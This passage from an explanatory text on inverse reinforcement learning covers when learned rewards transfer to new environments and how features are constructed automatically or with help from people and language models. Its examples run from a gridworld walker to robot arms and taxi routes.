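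The researchers also trained a four-legged simulated robot and then disabled two of its legs. AIRL's state-only reward produced a new crawling gait that scored 130, whereas the policy copied with GAIL scored −59. Training directly on the true reward gave a much higher score of 316.

Leaving actions out of the reward can lower performance when the environment doesn't change. On four such imitation tasks, AIRL scored lower each time with state-only rewards, and on one of them, a running robot, the score fell from 1,840 to 892. Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Encoding Dynamic Information in Reward Shaping*, report that adversarial methods of this type also perform poorly when outcomes are random. Their version includes an estimate of the transition probabilities in the shaping term.

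### Experts in more than one environment

If the reward has to depend on actions, the designer can observe experts who have the same reward in different environments. Cao and colleagues require these environments to be sufficiently different. In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) turned this requirement into a test that a computer can run.

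For a soft-optimal expert, each environment gives the reward in terms of an unknown function $v$ of the state. Since both experts have the same reward, the two expressions must agree:

$$\log\pi_1(a\mid s)+v_1(s)-\gamma E_1[v_1(s')]=\log\pi_2(a\mid s)+v_2(s)-\gamma E_2[v_2(s')].$$

On the walker's grid, this gives 100 linear equations for 50 unknowns. The reward is determined up to a constant exactly when the matrix of these equations has rank 49, which leaves only one free direction. The matrix contains only transition probabilities and discount factors, so a designer who knows them can check this rank before collecting any demonstrations.

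Some rewards fail the test no matter how many experts the designer watches. Suppose the state includes the weather, which the walker can't influence. A bonus for rainy days doesn't change the walker's decisions, so the designer can't infer it from behavior. But the designer doesn't need to know the bonus in a new environment where the walker still can't influence the weather. Rolland and colleagues therefore give a weaker condition, under which the reward transfers to a particular environment if watching an expert there would reveal nothing new about it. In a windy grid with 400 states, four experts under different wind patterns were enough for transfer to any other pattern, although the reward remained ambiguous.

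The test is easier to pass when the reward uses only a few features. Rolland and colleagues applied it to a model of a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity varies for reasons outside its control. The model has 400 states and 20 actions. With a separate reward for every state-action pair, the matrix had rank 552, short of the 799 required. When they restricted the reward to a weighted sum of three features (sales, remaining capital and investment), two environments determined the weights exactly.

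#### Two environments that are almost the same

The rank test is yes-or-no and assumes perfect knowledge of both experts' policies. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) uses a two-state example to show that passing the test doesn't guarantee that a reward will transfer when demonstrations are limited. The expert earns 1 for each step in state 1. In the first environment, actions have no effect. In the second, one action slightly changes the probability of one transition. The pair passes the rank test, but a reward with the wrong sign fits both experts almost perfectly because their actions have so little effect on the transitions. In a third environment, where actions do matter, a learner with that reward loses about 4.8, on a scale where being in state 1 forever is worth 10.

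Their remedy is to measure how different the environments are. Each environment has its own set of reward changes that don't affect behavior there, and an angle $\theta$ describes how much the two sets differ, apart from the constants they share. Suppose the learned reward is wrong by at most $\hat\varepsilon$ for each expert, in the sense that each expert's behavior is within $\hat\varepsilon$ of optimal under it. Then the loss in any new environment is at most

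$$\frac{\hat\varepsilon}{C\,\sin^2(\theta/2)},$$

where $C$ depends on the task. The demonstrations from each environment narrow the reward down to a strip. Two strips that cross at right angles overlap in a small area, but nearly parallel strips overlap for a long way.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour tested this on a windy grid with one expert in a north wind and another in an east wind. As the winds got stronger, the two environments differed more, and the learned rewards transferred better to a south wind and to a grid with relabeled actions. The guarantee is very conservative because $C$ can be exponentially small in the planning horizon with ordinary entropy regularization. With a single expert, they can guarantee transfer only to environments similar to the original.

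#### Choosing where the expert should demonstrate

A designer who can change the environment can choose which versions to show the expert. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose the environment that would add the most information about weights that are still uncertain. They used indicator features in all their experiments. In one experiment, they had 10 training environments with 20 states and 5 actions, collected 100 demonstrations, and then measured the worst loss in 1,000 new environments.

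| What was learned, and from where | Training environments all about equally different | Some similar, some very different |
|---|---|---|
| Reward, environments chosen for information | 2.9 | 12.6 |
| Reward, environments used in rotation | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| Reward, one environment | 18.2 | 24.4 |
| Cloned policy, one environment | 15.1 | 20.0 |

Losses are multiplied by 100. The last two rows show that, with indicators and a single environment, the learned reward transferred worse than a cloned policy, contrary to the old expectation that rewards transfer better than policies.

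On 100 random mazes with 49 cells, choosing the maze took 20 demonstrations to reach the accuracy that rotation reached with 100. The method often picked mazes whose goals were walled off. An expert who can't reach any goal wanders at random, which shows that the reachable cells all have the same reward.

Villin and colleagues' guarantee for new environments has two terms. One shrinks as demonstrations accumulate. The other comes from weights that matter in the new environment but don't affect behavior in any of the available ones, so more demonstrations don't reduce it.

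### Averaging the rewards that fit

Sometimes a designer has only one environment and no reason to prefer any feature. For this case, *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) proposes using the average, or centroid, of the rewards that fit the demonstrations. Choosing any one of these rewards is risky, and planning for the worst of them can be too cautious and hard to compute.

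The policy with the smallest average loss across the candidate rewards is the best policy for the average reward. Under each candidate, a policy's loss is the best possible value minus the policy's value. The best possible value doesn't depend on which policy the designer picks, so minimizing average loss means maximizing average value. Because a policy's value is linear in the reward, its average value equals its value under the average reward.

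The set of rewards is infinite, so the average depends on how the designer bounds it. Giving equal weight to all rewards between −1 and 1 favors some policies, because they are optimal for a larger share of those rewards. The paper instead limits the size of the value function and of the advantages (how much better or worse each action is than the policy's own choice). With suitable limits, every deterministic policy is optimal for an equal share of the rewards.

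For an optimal, deterministic expert, the resulting average, after rescaling, is a reward of 1 for the demonstrated action and 0 for every other action in each state the expert visited. In unvisited states, the paper's algorithm gives every action a reward of 1 divided by the number of actions, which is ¼ on the walker's grid. For a soft-optimal expert, the average is $\log\pi(a\mid s)$, the logarithm of the cloned policy.

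Planning with this reward in the original environment reproduces optimal behavior from the expert's starting point. From elsewhere on the grid, the walker returns to the demonstrated route. (We count the target as a visited state, with a reward of 1 per step.) From the bottom left corner, the walker goes up to the expert's start and follows the whole detour, taking 10 moves instead of 6. From the dry cell just below the patch, returning through the water scores the same as returning on dry ground, because all unvisited cells have the same reward.

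If someone swaps the effects of "up" and "down", a walker following the centroid reward goes from the start straight through the water. Following the detour would now require actions that the expert never took in those cells, so they get no reward. A learner whose reward features are distance and wetness would choose the opposite action and still go around the water.

The paper's simulations used a 10 by 10 grid, and the new environment reversed all four directions. The planned policies closely resembled the policies that best reproduced the expert's visits to each state-action pair, which means the learner tried to replay the expert's actions. The simulations compared its behavior with the expert's, not with a true reward, so they don't show whether the expert would have wanted this. The method is a reasonable default for a designer who has no other information, such as knowledge that wetness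 might matter.

### Wet cells that are also dark

A reward learned from task-specific features can carry the wrong objective into a new environment. Suppose that during the demonstrations a tree shades exactly the three wet cells, and the designer supplies features for distance and darkness but not wetness. The learner then penalizes dark cells, and on this grid that reward has zero representation error. Demonstrations from a soft-optimal expert determine both weights. A check for low confidence would not reveal the problem, because the expert looks entirely rational.

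If the patch is in full sun in another garden with the same map, the learner walks straight through it and gets a value of −25.2 instead of −19.5. In a third garden, where the same cells are shaded but dry, the learner goes round them unnecessarily and gets −19.5 instead of −9.0. State indicators wouldn't carry over this mistake, or anything useful, to a garden with different cells.

Adding the wet feature doesn't solve the problem if the demonstrations stay the same. Wetness and darkness have equal values in every cell, so the data determine only the sum of their weights, here −20. A penalty on squared weights splits this sum equally, giving −10 each. The detour is worthwhile only if the wetness weight is about −13 or lower, so in full sun the learner wades through the patch.

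More demonstrations in the first garden can't help. If we treat the cells of all the gardens as states of one large environment, the expert can't reach the sunlit wet cells, and the missing information falls under the term that never shrinks in Villin and colleagues' guarantee. The designer needs a demonstration where the two features differ. An expert who walks through dry shade shows that the penalty for darkness is below 13, but the penalty for wetness could still be only about 7 of the 20. An expert who goes round a sunlit puddle is more useful, because the detour shows directly that the penalty for wetness alone is above 13.

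The random-walker simulation from the previous section reveals the overlap between water and darkness before anyone demonstrates anything, but only if the designer has supplied both features, not darkness alone. Dropping either feature is harmless in the original garden, but elsewhere, which one is dropped determines whether the learner avoids water or shade.

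## Finding features automatically

The designer who supplied darkness but not wetness had to guess which properties of a cell would matter. To avoid guessing, a designer can list everything the map or the sensors record and have a program search the list for the few features that explain the expert's choices. Giving every entry its own weight isn't enough, because the extra weights need more data and a weighted sum still can't express a combination such as "bad if wet, unless the target is in the next cell".

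### Conjunctions from a regression tree

*Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Popović and Koltun, 2010) proposed FIRL, an early automatic search for features. The designer supplies demonstrations from an optimal expert, the transition probabilities and a large collection of component features, which are simple properties of a state. FIRL returns a reward and the features it uses. Each feature is a logical conjunction of components, such as "dry and at most two cells from the target".

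*A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and *Neuroevolution-Based Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) outline the procedure, which alternates between fitting a reward and fitting features to it:

1. Start with an empty list of features.
2. Use quadratic programming to find a reward for every state that makes the demonstrated actions optimal, while staying as close as possible to a weighted sum of the current features.
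3. Fit a regression tree to this reward. The tree splits the states in two according to one component feature, then splits each group again, always choosing the split that leaves the rewards within each group most alike.
4. Cut the tree back to a smaller one that fits almost as well. Each remaining leaf becomes a feature, equal to 1 in the states that reach the leaf and 0 elsewhere. Return to step 2 with the new features.

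Suppose the component features for the walker's grid include wetness, shade and "distance at most $j$" for each $j$, and step 2 finds the true reward. Splitting on wetness would remove 94 percent of the squared variation among the 25 rewards, so the tree would split on it first. Levine and colleagues point out that the constructed features can be used to transfer the reward to any new environment where the component features are well defined, which here includes other maps.

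Trees suit rewards that take a few distinct levels, but they need many leaves for rewards that change steadily. Reproducing the walker's reward exactly takes nine leaves, seven for the dry distances and two for the wet ones, whereas using distance and wetness as features takes two weights. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) notes that FIRL also doesn't suit continuous states, still needs a designer to write the component features, and requires the reward to be expressible as conjunctions.

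Levine and colleagues tested FIRL on a simulated highway with two experts. The "lawful" expert drove fast but kept its speed down in the right lane, and the "outlaw" expert drove fast except near police cars. The table shows the results for the lawful expert.

| Method | Actions mispredicted | Distance from expert's feature expectations | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0% | 0 | 2.41 |
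| FIRL | 22.9% | 0.025 | 2.31 |
| MMPBoost, started from one speed feature | 24.1% | 0.088 | 2.41 |
| MMPBoost | 27.2% | 0.113 | 1.07 |
| MMP | 27.0% | 0.111 | 1.07 |
| Abbeel and Ng's method | 38.6% | 0.202 | 1.05 |
| Random baseline | 42.7% | 0.220 | 1.05 |

Maximum margin planning (MMP) learns one weight per feature. MMPBoost adds features by training classifiers to separate the states on the expert's path from those on the best path under the current reward.

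Abbeel and Ng's algorithm barely beat the random baseline, although it had done well on a similar highway with 15 well-chosen features. Levine and colleagues attribute MMPBoost's poor results to irrelevant features, and the same explanation probably applies here. The version in the third row matched the expert's average speed exactly, but videos showed it speeding in the right lane, so summary statistics can mislead. That version's classifiers compared only two paths at a time, whereas FIRL's optimization considers every state. FIRL chose a different action from the expert in more than a fifth of cases, but many of those differences were probably harmless, since its feature expectations closely matched the expert's.

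### Learning how relevant each feature is

FIRL assumes an expert who makes no mistakes, so it has to build features that justify any mistakes in the data. The same researchers' next method, GPIRL, assumes a soft-optimal expert instead. Levine, Popović and Koltun (2011), in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, model the reward as a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions in which similar inputs tend to have similar outputs. A formula called the kernel defines "similar":

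$$k(x,x')=\beta\exp\Big(-\tfrac12\sum_i\lambda_i\,(x_i-x'_i)^2\Big).$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are the feature lists of two states, $\beta$ sets the overall size of the rewards, and $\lambda_i\ge 0$ is the relevance of feature $i$. Suppose a wet cell and a dry cell are the same distance from the target. If wetness has a relevance of 10, the correlation between their rewards is $e^{-5}$, or about 0.007, so the rewards can differ freely. If the relevance is 0.01, the correlation is 0.995, and the rewards must be almost the same.

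GPIRL learns the relevances together with the rewards at selected states, called inducing points. It maximizes the probability of the demonstrations plus a term that favors simple kernels, minus a penalty of $\sum_i\log(1+\lambda_i)$ that pushes the relevance of unhelpful features toward zero. It then interpolates between the inducing points to get the reward at any other state, including states on a new map. A state unlike all the inducing points gets a reward near zero, which on the walker's grid would make an unfamiliar cell as attractive as the target.

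The time for each optimization step grows with the cube of the number of inducing points, so on large problems Levine and colleagues place these points only at the demonstrated states and some random others. In principle, a reward with two constant regions needs only two well-placed points, however many states there are.

The main test, objectworld, is a 32 by 32 grid with colored objects scattered at random. A cell is good if it is within 3 cells of color 1 and within 2 of color 2, bad if it is near color 1 only, and neutral otherwise. The features are distances to the nearest object of each color, and most of the colors are irrelevant. No weighted sum of "near color 1" and "near color 2" can express this reward. If good, bad and neutral cells are worth 1, −2 and 0, then "near color 1" must have a weight of −2 and "near color 2" a weight of 3, but this gives a cell near color 2 alone a reward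 of 3 instead of 0.

With 16 or more eight-step demonstrations, GPIRL's rewards produced behavior as good as the true reward did, on both the original grid and four new random ones. Maximum entropy with a weighted sum did worse, and so did FIRL, whose rewards became too complex because the demonstrations contained mistakes.

A highway test used an expert who slowed down near police. On the training highway, the earlier methods did almost as well as GPIRL when the features were discrete, but GPIRL did much better on new highways. Testing the learned rewards only on the training highway would have given little reason to prefer one method. Human demonstrations gave similar results.

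Levine and colleagues chose these tasks because they are hard for weighted sums of features, and they expect maximum entropy to perform about as well as GPIRL when good linear features are already known. GPIRL can also get stuck in a poor solution, and with one version of the kernel it needed several random restarts to find a good one reliably.

### A prior over conjunctions

GPIRL's relevances show which features matter, but its reward is an interpolation and is hard to read. Choi and Kim (2013), in *Bayesian Nonparametric Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, returned to readable conjunctions while still allowing for mistakes. They call the supplied properties atomic features and the conjunctions composite features.

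Each atomic feature can appear in a conjunction as is, appear negated ("not shaded"), or be absent, so $M$ atomic features allow up to $3^M$ conjunctions. Choi and Kim's highway has 31 atomic features, which gives about 620 trillion. They therefore use a prior to set how likely each conjunction is before any data arrive.

The prior uses the Indian buffet process, which assigns atomic features to composite features one at a time. The $m$-th atomic feature joins each existing composite with probability $\zeta/m$, where $\zeta$ is the number of atomic features already in it, and then starts a random number of new composites, $\alpha/m$ on average. The designer doesn't have to fix the number of composites, and a small $\alpha$ keeps it low. A second part of the prior favors rewards that use few atomic features overall.

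The learner then samples rewards that are plausible given both the prior and the demonstrations. It repeatedly adds, removes or negates an atomic feature, or adjusts a weight, and tends to keep changes that make the expert's actions more probable. The final reward is the average of the samples.

Composite features can overlap, which tree leaves can't. If a walker dislikes ten unrelated hazards, ten overlapping features are enough, but a tree may need 1,024 leaves to cover every combination. On objectworld, Choi and Kim's method found 4 features where FIRL produced 21:

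| Weight | Learned feature |
|---|---|
| 8.61 | near color 1 and near color 2 |
| −11.53 | near color 1 and not near color 2 |
| −7.29 | near color 1, not near color 2, and less than 9 cells from color 3 |
| 0.51 | at least 9 cells from color 3 |

The first two are exactly the right conjunctions. However, the true reward doesn't depend on color 3, yet the learned penalty is −18.8 near it and −11.0 farther away. The true penalty is twice as large as the bonus for being near both colors, while the learned penalty is 2.2 times as large near color 3 and 1.2 times as large elsewhere. This matters little if objects of color 3 are everywhere, and more if they are rare.

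Choi and Kim's method did better than FIRL and about as well as GPIRL on both the original grids and new ones when the expert was optimal. When a fifth of the expert's actions were random, it did better than both methods. On the highway, GPIRL did slightly better.

They also used real data from San Francisco, covering 500 trips by 10 taxis over 20,531 road segments.

| Method | Turns predicted | Route predicted |
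|---|---|---|
| Shortest path | 77.1% | 32.9% |
| Maximum entropy, atomic features | 80.3% | 42.8% |
| Bayesian method, atomic features | 85.0% | 46.9% |
| Choi and Kim's method, composite features | 86.3% | 48.7% |

The last two rows give the fairest estimate of what constructing features added, because they use similar models of the driver. The gain on routes was about two percentage points, but with standard errors of 0.9 and 0.7, it could be partly luck.

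The learned features are easy to interpret. The largest penalty is for hard left turns, and the next largest is for any turn on a highway except a soft right, such as an exit ramp. The reward also penalizes roads with speed limits above 40 miles per hour, which Choi and Kim attribute to most trips being short, with an average of 2.27 miles. Using this reward to plan a trip across the state would therefore route the driver along side streets.

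### Neural networks

Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner (2015), in *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the weighted sum with a neural network that takes a description of the state and outputs its reward. Training needs only a small change to the maximum entropy method. Write $\mu_E(s)$ for how often the expert visits state $s$, and $\mu_\pi(s)$ for how often the current soft-optimal policy does. The parameters $\theta$ then move in the direction

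$$\sum_s\big(\mu_E(s)-\mu_\pi(s)\big)\,\frac{\partial r(s)}{\partial\theta}.$$

The first factor raises the reward of states that the expert visits more often than the learner, and the second converts this into changes in the network. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, $\partial r(s)/\partial w_i$ is $\phi_i(s)$, and the expression becomes the difference in feature expectations from the original method.

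The network still has features in a sense, because its last layer takes a weighted sum of numbers that the earlier layers compute. But training changes those numbers along with the weights, and nobody has to specify them.

On objectworld, the network needed more demonstrations to match GPIRL, and it overfitted slightly more when irrelevant colors were added. Wulfmeier and colleagues then designed a harder test, binaryworld, in which every cell is red or blue. A cell's reward is positive if exactly four of the nine cells in the 3 by 3 block around it are blue, negative if exactly five are, and zero otherwise.

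GPIRL did poorly with limited data because its kernel treats a block with four blue cells and one with five as similar when they differ in a single cell, although their rewards have opposite signs. Conjunctions also did poorly, and Wulfmeier and colleagues calculate that a full description would need 512 of them, one for each pattern of colors. A network, which can add up the blue cells and apply a nonlinear function to the total, recovered the reward accurately. A designer who knew that only the count mattered could have supplied ten indicators, one for each count from 0 to 9, and learned a weight for each.

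In a further experiment, Wulfmeier and colleagues stopped supplying distances or neighbors' colors and gave the network only the contents of each cell. To find spatial patterns, they added convolutional layers, which apply the same small filter at every position on the grid. This version needed more demonstrations to approach the performance of the version with supplied features. It could not have done better, because the experimenters had calculated the true reward from those features.

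Designers still make assumptions about the reward when they choose the network. A convolutional layer gives the same local pattern the same reward anywhere on the map, and it requires a regular grid. Two 3 by 3 layers together cover a 5 by 5 block. If the other layers process one cell at a time, water three cells away can't affect a cell's reward, just as if the designer had left it out of the features. *Watch This* (2016), a later paper on planning paths through cities, introduced two extended architectures to fix shortcomings of the original network. One pools neighboring values so that small shifts in the input matter less.

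A table of indicators can't cover text, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) allows about $10^{470}$ texts of 100 tokens. Designers of rewards for language models usually start from a network already trained to predict text. The network converts a text into a list of numbers $h(\text{text})$, often several thousand long, and the reward is $w\cdot h(\text{text})$. The reward is still linear, but its features come from learning to predict text rather than from a designer. If designers keep the network fixed, they only have to learn the weights $w$. In practice they often adjust the network too, and they usually learn the reward from people's comparisons between answers rather than from demonstrations.

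### What to count instead of parameters

The number of weights is a reasonable guide to how many demonstrations a learner needs when the reward is a weighted sum, but a poor one when the reward is a network. A small change $\Delta\theta$ in the network's parameters changes the reward of state $s$ by approximately $\frac{\partial r(s)}{\partial\theta}\cdot\Delta\theta$, so the gradient plays the role of the feature list. The number of demonstrations needed depends on how many independent patterns of reward such changes can produce, and how strongly those patterns affect behavior. The walker's grid has 25 cells, so there can be at most 25 independent patterns, even if the network has a million parameters.

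Many parameter changes don't affect the reward. For example, in a network where each hidden unit outputs the larger of zero and its input, doubling every weight into a unit and halving every weight out of it leaves the reward unchanged.

A function with few parameters can also be very flexible. The function $\sin(wx)$ has one parameter, but by choosing $w$ we can produce any pattern of positive and negative values at the points $x=0.1,\ 0.01,\ 0.001$ and so on. Conversely, GPIRL may learn rewards at hundreds of inducing points, but if every feature's relevance is close to zero, those rewards must be nearly equal, so it effectively learns one number.

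The effective dimension that Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour define captures part of this, since it ignores weights that don't affect behavior. But their theorem assumes that the designer fixed the features before collecting the demonstrations. It doesn't cover a network whose features change during training or a short list of features that a program selected using the same demonstrations.

### Selecting from a list of polynomials

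*Automated Feature Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Baimukashev, Alcan and Kyrki, 2024) returns to weighted sums, this time for machines with continuous states. The candidate features are the state variables and all products of two variables, including squares. With $d$ variables, there are $d+d(d+1)/2$ candidates. CartPole, a simulated cart that balances a pole, has 4 variables and so 14 candidates. A learner that matches the expert's average value for every candidate also matches the mean and covariance of the expert's states.

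To choose among the candidates, they use the maximum entropy model, in which the log-probability of a path is its total reward minus a constant. If a feature belongs in the reward, its total along a path should help predict how probable the path is. The method has four steps:

1. Estimate how common each state is in the expert's data, by placing a small bell curve on every recorded state and adding up the curves.
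2. Sum the logarithms of these estimates along each demonstration to give it a score.
3. Test each candidate separately for how well its total predicts the score, and keep the best ones.
4. Learn weights for those features with the maximum entropy method.

They compared policies trained on the resulting rewards with policies trained on other feature sets. Higher scores are better.

| Features | Pendulum | CartPole | Acrobot |
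|---|---|---|---|
| State variables only | −468 | 8 | −500 |
| All candidates | −221 | 115 | −132 |
| Hand-picked | −214 | 93 | −500 |
| Selected automatically | −217 | 455 | −135 |
| Benchmark with the true reward | −157 | 500 | −74 |

Selecting features made a large difference only on CartPole. On the other two tasks, using every candidate worked about as well. Baimukashev and colleagues suspect that chance correlations misled the learner given all 14 CartPole candidates. The hand-picked features got the worst possible score on Acrobot after repeated attempts to improve them, though a designer with a better idea might have done well.

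The follow-up, *Learning Transparent Reward Models via Unsupervised Feature Selection* (Baimukashev, Alcan and colleagues, 2025), moved to simulated walking robots with 11 to 27 state variables. It added products of three variables and scored each path by how probable each state is given the one before. It also included paths from a poorly trained robot, with low scores, so that the selection step could contrast them with the expert's paths. The learner had 150 demonstrations per robot.

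| | HalfCheetah | Walker2d | Hopper | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of features kept | 12 | 16 | 10 | 20 |
| Score, selected features | 5,514 | 3,108 | 2,110 | 2,236 |
| Score, hand-picked features | 4,991 | 1,233 | 975 | 1,095 |
| Score, state variables only | 4,923 | 1,157 | 1,222 | 1,681 |
| Score, AIRL | 5,264 | 1,856 | 1,289 | −1,189 |
| Score, expert | 6,806 | 4,242 | 2,901 | 1,970 |

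On the first three robots, the selected features reached 73 to 81 percent of the expert's score. On Ant they scored above the expert on average, but both scores had standard deviations of nearly 1,000, so the difference means little. The paper counts 609 parameters in AIRL's reward network. Baimukashev and colleagues attribute AIRL's lower scores to the small amount of data, though it came close on HalfCheetah. All the experts were trained programs, so how well the method works with human demonstrations is unknown.

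The learned rewards are short enough to read. HalfCheetah's has 12 terms, six of which contain its forward speed. The true reward increases with distance covered and decreases with the force the joints apply. Neither is among the state variables, so the method had to substitute speeds and joint angles. Total learned reward still had a correlation of 0.78 with total true reward across the expert's runs. When Baimukashev and colleagues doubled the weight on forward speed, the average speed rose from 0.12 to 0.17, and halving the weight lowered the speed to 0.09, although speeds varied about as much within each version as between versions.

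Learning weights for 12 features is harder when the features must also be selected than when they are fixed in advance. If the candidates include every distinct product of up to three variables, HalfCheetah has 1,139 candidates and about $10^{28}$ possible sets of 12. A union bound over those sets adds the natural logarithm of that number, about 64. This term is modest compared with the difficulty of learning 1,139 separate weights, but counting only the 12 selected weights leaves it out.

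Testing each feature separately can also pick the wrong one. In the walker example, the two detours have the same distance, wetness and probability, and the direct route differs from them in all three, so distance and wetness both predict the probability perfectly. A designer who keeps only the top feature could keep distance alone and give it the wrong-signed weight found earlier. If the walker always took the same route, every demonstration would get the same score, leaving no variation for the features to predict.

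### What the inputs and demonstrations leave out

If the list of components for the walker's grid includes rows and columns but not wetness, FIRL can still build the feature "column 3, from row 2 to row 4", which describes the wet patch exactly. The reward then explains the expert's behavior perfectly, but, as with state indicators, the penalty stays on the same cells when the patch moves. If the list also left out position, and a wet cell and a dry one had the same value for every remaining component, no tree, kernel or network could give them different rewards.

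A complete list of features doesn't help if two of them always occur together in the demonstrations. In the garden where a tree shaded exactly the wet cells, GPIRL's kernel depends only on the sum of the relevances of wetness and darkness, so the penalty on relevance determines how that sum is divided. If the sum is 10, the penalty is $\log 11\approx 2.4$ when one feature has all of it and $2\log 6\approx 3.6$ when the two share it equally. GPIRL therefore favors making one feature relevant and dropping the other, but the data don't determine which.

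Levine and colleagues suggest using the Gaussian process's uncertainty to request more demonstrations where the reward is unclear. That would help with states unlike any the expert visited. But if GPIRL has inferred a reward that depends only on darkness, a sunlit puddle has the same relevant features as a dry sunlit cell, which the demonstrations covered well. The estimated uncertainty at the puddle would be low, so the learner would walk into the water without requesting a demonstration.

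## Asking people and language models for missing features

A person who sees the learner step into a sunlit puddle can explain that it should avoid water, not shade. The learner can get this information from demonstrations only if some of them include water without shade or shade without water. Several methods therefore identify the relevant features by asking people or language models, and use demonstrations mainly to set the weights.

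### Guiding a robot through a feature

In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, Bobu and colleagues have people teach a feature by moving the robot. To teach a robot arm about closeness to a laptop, the person places the arm's hand directly above the laptop, then guides it away until the distance feels safe. The recorded states form a feature trace, along which the feature's value should only decrease. The person doesn't have to assign a number to any state.

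A neural network then learns a function $\phi(s)$ from the order of the states. The model gives the probability that state $s$ has a higher value than state $s'$ as

$$P\big(\phi(s)>\phi(s')\big)=\frac{e^{\phi(s)}}{e^{\phi(s)}+e^{\phi(s')}}.$$

Training pushes this probability toward 1 whenever $s$ comes before $s'$ in a trace. It pushes the probability toward one half for the first states of two different traces, and likewise for their last states, so that all traces start at the same high value and end at the same low one. If a trace starts or ends partway between these values, the person can give a percentage instead. A trace of 31 states, the average length in the experiments, contains 465 ordered pairs. Ten such traces supply 4,650 ordered pairs, plus 90 pairs of states that should be equal. The network's output then becomes a feature like any other, and demonstrations or physical corrections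 determine its weight.

Traces also cover states that good demonstrations avoid. Someone who wants to protect a laptop would not demonstrate carrying coffee over it, but the trace starts with the coffee above the laptop.

Bobu and colleagues taught a seven-joint arm six features. They measured the error at 10,000 random positions within the arm's reach and divided it by an untrained network's error. The error fell with more traces. Four traces were enough for height above the table and distance from a laptop. A feature with high values above either of two objects and somewhat lower values between them needed more, and after ten traces the network had learned only its general shape.

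The network could use either 27 coordinates of the joints and objects or 9 numbers for the hand's orientation. When it had both, it learned coincidental patterns in the traces, so each feature used only one group of inputs.

On the walker's grid, someone could teach wetness by leading the walker out of the patch. The trace should stop at the first dry cell. If it continued, training would give nearer dry cells higher values than farther ones, and the feature would measure closeness to water. The network would also need the patch's location as an input, or the feature would still mark the old cells as wet when the water moved. The laptop feature worked at a new location because the laptop's position was an input and the traces covered several positions.

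#### Compared with learning from raw coordinates

The alternative was a deep network that learned the whole reward from demonstrations, without traces. In one set of tests, the robot had two features and lacked a third. The reward that used the taught feature was closer to the true reward than the network's was at every amount of data, although the network received more recorded states.

In a second set of experiments, the robot started with no features. When the reward depended only on height above the table, ten demonstrations were enough for the deep network to produce behavior as good as the other learner's. When the reward depended on two or three features, the network did worse, even though it had 20 or 30 demonstrations and the other learner had only two or three, plus ten traces per feature.

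These traces came from people who knew the algorithm. Bobu and colleagues also asked 12 newcomers, all with technical backgrounds, to teach three features by dragging a simulated arm with a mouse. When the robot lacked only one feature, using the newcomers' version of it still gave better rewards than the deep network did, but rewards built entirely from newcomers' features were not reliably better. The deep network had an advantage in that comparison because it learned from expert demonstrations on the physical robot.

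Some features are hard to teach with traces. For example, a person who wants a "comfortable" handover may not know where to start the trace.

### Telling the reward what to ignore

Most people would find it easier to say "stay away from the laptop" than to demonstrate it ten times by guiding a robot arm. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek et al., 2025) uses such instructions to limit what a reward can depend on. In the paper, a robot arm hands over a coffee mug, and the state consists of 19 numbers that give the position and orientation of the hand and the positions of a person, a laptop and the table. A language model takes the instruction and a description of these numbers, and marks each number as relevant (1) or irrelevant (0). For the laptop instruction, it should keep the positions of the hand and the laptop.

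The reward network still receives all 19 numbers, along with the instruction. During training, the method adds random noise to one irrelevant number at a time and penalizes any change in the reward:

$$L_{\text{mask}}=\sum_{s}\sum_{j}(1-m_j)\,\big|r(s^{(j)})-r(s)\big|,$$

where $m_j$ is the mark for number $j$ and $s^{(j)}$ is the state with noise added to that number. The full objective is the usual maximum entropy loss plus $\lambda$ times this penalty.

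If the penalty reaches zero, the reward for the laptop instruction varies with only 6 of the 19 numbers. The network has as many parameters as before, but far fewer reward functions could explain the demonstrations. The network still has to learn from them that the reward depends on the distance between hand and laptop.

For a linear reward, each state adds $\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum|w_j|$ to the penalty on average, because noise drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 averages ½. The sum covers only the inputs that the language model labels irrelevant. The linear program for state indicators used the same kind of penalty to favor rewards with many zeros, but did not limit it to irrelevant inputs.

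A simpler method sets the inputs the language model judges irrelevant to zero. If the model wrongly rules out wetness, the result is the same as never supplying that feature. With a penalty instead, strong evidence in the demonstrations can still give wetness a weight.

Hwang and colleagues tested this on simulated preferences, which assigned a positive, negative or zero weight to each of five features, such as distance from the table. They measured how often the learned reward picked the better of two trajectories. A network that received the instruction but no mask needed up to 4.7 times as many demonstrations to match one trained with the penalty. With perfect masks, zeroing the inputs also beat the network without a mask. With masks from GPT-4o, a 2024 language model, zeroing did poorly, while the penalty kept most of its advantage.

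On a real robot arm, with 1,200 demonstrations from two experts, the trajectories chosen under the learned rewards fell short of the best available ones. Compared with using no mask, the language model's masks reduced this shortfall by 45 percent, and perfect masks reduced it by 59 percent.

#### When the instruction is vague

When people leave out the object and say only "stay away", as they often do, a second language model compares the demonstration with the shortest path between the same two points and proposes a fuller instruction. If the arm swung wide of the laptop, the model should propose "stay away from the laptop". Its proposals were right 76 percent of the time on six simple preferences.

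| Instruction | Share of marked inputs that were relevant | Share of relevant inputs that the model marked |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 79% | 100% |
| Vague | 53% | 91% |
| Vague, then clarified | 71% | 88% |

The last column matters more for missing features, because excluding a relevant input is nearly the same as missing a feature, while keeping an irrelevant one means the model needs some extra data. Clarifying a vague instruction removed many irrelevant inputs but did not recover the relevant ones that the model had excluded.

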